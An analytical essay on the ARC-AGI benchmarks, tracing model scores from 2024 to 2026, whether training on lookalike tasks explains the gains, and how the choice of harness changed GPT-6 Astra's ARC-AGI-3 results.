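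Scores rose in 2024 with test-time training, in which a model trains on the example pairs of a new task before answering it. The ARChitects won that year's competition with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not publish its solution. Test-time training is a form of adaptation, but a model that uses it may also have trained on many similar tasks beforehand.

The best evidence of adaptation without such training comes from CompressARC, a much weaker system that Chollet and colleagues describe. It is a network with only 76,000 weights, which starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle during the test. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Coverage can't explain these successes, because the network had no earlier training data. Its designers did, however, choose a structure that suits ARC's grids.

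In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also disclosed that o3 had been trained on the public training tasks. This training had exposed o3 to the format and general style of the private tasks, though not to the tasks themselves.

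ARC-AGI-2 kept the first version's format but made the rules more complex. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet intended it to test whether systems can combine familiar concepts in new ways, and that o3 barely reached 1 to 2%. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark in March 2025, language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%. The Decoder also reports that the ARChitects' system scored 53.5% on the first version and 3% on the second.

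That fall might mean that the system had learned the first version's kind of task rather than a general way to find rules. But the new tasks were also harder, so a system that adapted well to simple rules and poorly to complicated ones could have shown the same fall. *ARC-AGI-3* says that people take about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

AI models came close to solving the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in about a year and a half. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for the company's new model.

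### Lookalike tasks and the colour code

ARC Prize's explanation is large-scale training on generated lookalike tasks, the process described at the start. Keeping the test tasks private doesn't protect a benchmark from this if they come from the same distribution as the public tasks, because lookalikes of the public tasks will also resemble the private ones.

Some teams do this openly. NVARC's winning entry relied heavily on generated training data as well as test-time training. Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues also make the explanation plausible, because training on lookalikes of half a benchmark raised scores on the other half almost as much as copying did. It is unclear whether the large AI companies have done the same, deliberately or otherwise.

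ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model received each grid as rows of digits. The prompt did not mention ARC or say that the digits stood for colours, yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC's displays use those colours for 3 and 6. A model picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right once in 90 attempts on average.

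This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material and that the model recognised the format. It doesn't show that Google generated lookalike tasks, because the model could have learned the colour code in ordinary pretraining from the public tasks, the code that displays them and the many discussions of them on the web. It also doesn't show how much the material helped, because learning the colour code doesn't give a model the rule of a private task.

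Chollet and colleagues accept most of these limits, writing that they cannot quantify the effect on scores or determine whether it was accidental or intentional. Chollet was less cautious in a February 2026 post, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, in which he predicted that scores on the next version would rise fast if big labs targeted it "like they did for ARC-2". The colour code doesn't support a claim about anyone's intentions.

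Evaluators could learn more by giving a model the same tasks with the digits shuffled. If its score fell, the model was probably relying on the usual digit for each colour. A steady score would be less informative, because developers who generate training tasks can easily shuffle the digits in those too.

### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to guard against two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means building an agent with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. A program that replays recorded human moves is an extreme case. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on lookalike games or by putting ARC strategies into its harness.

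ARC Prize leaves public games out of its official scores to prevent task-specific overfitting. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition. There is a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because ARC Prize sends their frames to a company's servers when it tests that company's model.

Domain-specific overfitting is harder to prevent. The designers gave the private games a wider range of mechanics, which have limited overlap with those in the public games. This makes the private games out-of-distribution relative to the public games, but not necessarily relative to a model's training data, because a developer who generates thousands of games can include mechanics that no public game uses. ARC Prize can also refuse to list a harness that contains ARC strategies, but it can't inspect the training data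 of a commercial model.

The private games are also much harder than the public ones, for both people and models. A model may therefore score lower on them because it overfitted to the public games or because the private games are harder.

ARC Prize's policy on harnesses was based partly on a test it ran itself. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with a harness from Duke University, up from 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

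The TR87 result shows that the model could read the frames and use the controls, so something else must have caused its earlier failure. ARC Prize also concludes that a harness built for familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder describes TR87 as the familiar game. But TR87 isn't one of the three games *ARC-AGI-3* lists as the researchers' targets. If the list is complete, the harness carried over very well to one new game and not at all to another. This difference is still a good reason to distrust scores from a few selected games, but it is weaker evidence that such harnesses don't generalise.

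### Scores in 2026

The scores below are for the semi-private games. All but the last use ARC Prize's official harness, which it now calls the Standard harness.

| Reported | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
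| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In 160 early runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize found that the models often identified what a key did without working out how it helped them win. They also repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Breakout, MiniGrid and CoinRun. These mistakes resemble those of the small transformers that put an unfamiliar task into the nearest training category. Training on many games evidently didn't guarantee success, and it sometimes led the models to test the wrong rules.

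GPT-5.6 Sol, released about three months after GPT-5.5, made fewer mistakes of this kind. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes ARC Prize's finding that it "correctly orients itself in a new environment first". It was the first frontier model to complete a game in ARC Prize's official tests. It usually worked out the main mechanics and then failed when it had to combine them into a long plan.

### The dispute over the harness

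In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that part of Sol's difficulty came from the official test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the history holds at most 42 frames. Opus 4.7 needed 37 actions to complete the first level of ka59, so a model playing at that pace would start to lose its earliest observations soon after reaching the second level.

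OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the private reasoning from one move to the next and using compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Both runs used the same model and games, so any earlier familiarity with the games was the same in both. The gain must have come from the harness, although the comparison doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

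OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This is consistent with describing them as games that "humans can solve", because a game can qualify even if most of its testers never finish it. Alberto's statement that humans reliably score above 90% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate.

OpenAI also pointed out that Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, had already addressed this kind of evidence in a 2025 talk. According to AI Engineer's summary, he argued that a model's training data contains material about Pokémon, so beating the game doesn't show whether the model learned during play or relied on recall. This objection applies less to OpenAI's example of *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's knowledge cutoff, although Sol may have learned much of what it needed from the original *Slay the Spire*.

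ARC Prize answered the argument about settings in September by testing Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different levels of reasoning effort:

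| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into the hidden reasoning and be lost after each move.

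The bottom row also suggests that preserving hidden reasoning doesn't fully explain the Provider Adapter's advantage. If "none" means there was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from something else, probably better handling of the long history. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, an article for the news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Sol's score with the other harness is only an estimate. According to OpenAI's score card, as quoted by the forum user intenex, Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%" with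 the settings that Astra used.

Astra is therefore far ahead of Sol under either harness, and the article's headline is overstated. The harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, but with similar help Sol would apparently still have trailed Astra by about 70 points.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result. It still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions but less suitable for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. The Provider Adapter is closer to how customers use the model. Its features are also general, unlike those of a harness with strategies for ARC games.

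Even instructions that look general can affect the score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and a set of command-line tasks, using the same code and tools for all three. Changing one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report difficulties raised its average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 points. The agent still did worse than one with a harness made for ARC-AGI-3, although that harness supplied no extra rules or solutions. When Rodionov had a script reset failed games, the general agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap.

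These results make it difficult to separate the model from the harness completely. The agent already had the information it needed about resets but used it less reliably than a short script did. A score on ARC-AGI-3 measures how well the whole system adapts, and two systems with the same model can differ considerably.

### Results on the public games

Scores on the 25 public games should be treated separately, because anyone can play the games, write about them and publish solutions. Sol's scores on these games can also vary widely.

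| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| Preserved reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| Coding agent that tests its own model of the game | Public | About 99% |

The last result comes from *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026). The agent writes a program that simulates the game, then replays its past actions in the simulation to check whether the predicted frames match the real ones. A mismatch shows that the simulation is wrong, and checking uses no actions in the game. With Sol, the agent completed every public level in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline.

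At the maximum reasoning effort, a version that only had to describe the game in words, not simulate it, also completed every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Both versions could write and run code.

Rodionov says that his results with Sol show only that the agent has mastered the public set. Sol came out after the games, so its training data may include them, and he didn't test the agent on private games. The result could reflect excellent adaptation, familiarity with the games, or some of each. The low score with the official harness doesn't rule out familiarity, since a model might have learned something about a game in training and still fail to retain its plan.

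### Did Astra adapt?

Astra's result on the semi-private games is harder to attribute to copying. Unless those games leaked, their layouts, controls and goals were not available to Astra in advance, so it had to get at least some of this information by playing, and to act on it. This is adaptation in the broad sense used here, whatever Astra's training included. It remains uncertain how much Astra had to work out and how different the games were from anything it had practised.

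ARC Prize's account of how Astra plays supports the view that it was working out the rules. Astra wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. ARC Prize also tried it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

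This looks very much like forming and revising a theory, but it doesn't show that the theory was unfamiliar. A programmer who has written many maze games would work much the same way. ARC Prize keeps its private games secret, so its published examples, including tu93, presumably come from the public set.

At high effort, Astra lost 45 points with the Standard harness, so its success depended heavily on what it could carry forward from earlier moves. A fixed habit that suited the games would have needed less memory. However, an agent also needs memory to carry out a long plan in a game it knows well, so this comparison isolates adaptation less well than hiding the results of the agent's actions would.

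Astra's efficiency is consistent with either explanation. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes in its launch post, takes this as a sign of "how efficiently it learns", but an agent that recognised familiar mechanics would also use fewer actions.

Counting actions also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra therefore used moves more efficiently than people did, but cost more per game.

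Developers could have trained on similar games. ARC Prize released three games in July 2025, more than a year before Astra came out, and the full public set in March 2026. A reader commenting on Alberto's article claims that companies always beat these benchmarks by building large collections of similar games, but offers no evidence that OpenAI did this.

OpenAI's disclosures leave open whether Astra's training included games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Its launch post attributes Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. A footnote says that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this concerns the harness, not the training. For o3, by contrast, the announcement said that the model had trained on ARC's public tasks.

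The explanation is probably a combination of two kinds of learning. Astra may have learned how to investigate a new system, by pressing a key, seeing what changes and testing a rule, from many games, puzzles and programming tasks. It may also have learned many mechanics, such as mirrors, switches and patrols, that it can recognise and recombine. The designers built their games from basic ideas about objects and space, so even a new combination of mechanics may include several familiar ones. DeepMind's AdA was in a similar position with its held-out tasks in XLand.

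To estimate how much similar games contributed, OpenAI could train a version of Astra without them, as researchers did with drawings and CLIP, though this would be extremely expensive for a model of Astra's size. ARC Prize could run a cheaper check by having Astra replay the private games with its memory intact, which would at least indicate how much it had to discover on its first attempt.

### Chollet's forecasts and the next tests

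Chollet's statements before the result support different interpretations of a rapid rise in scores. In the February post he expected frontier models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and warned that direct targeting would make scores rise quickly. But Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports him as saying that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence. If targeting can produce a rapid rise, speed alone can't show that the progress is general.

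According to a comment in the same Hacker News discussion, Chollet wrote after Astra's release that the progress had taken about six months instead of the year he had anticipated. His original forecast had depended on how much developers targeted the benchmark. The early arrival could therefore mean that general abilities improved faster than he expected, or that developers targeted the benchmark more.

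ARC Prize now finds that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports.

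One reason for this caution is that the games are much simpler than most situations outside them. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a fixed goal. An agent can therefore rely on a rule after testing it a few times. It doesn't have to decide whether a failure was bad luck, as the agent with the jamming doors did, or whether a goal is worth pursuing.

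Alberto reported in July that ARC Prize was already working on ARC-AGI-4. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version does the same. These would be very different tests, and a low score on them could result from greater difficulty as well as greater novelty, as it could when ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version. To find out how far Astra can adapt, the designers would also need tasks that people find no harder than the current games, but with a different interface and different kinds of rules.
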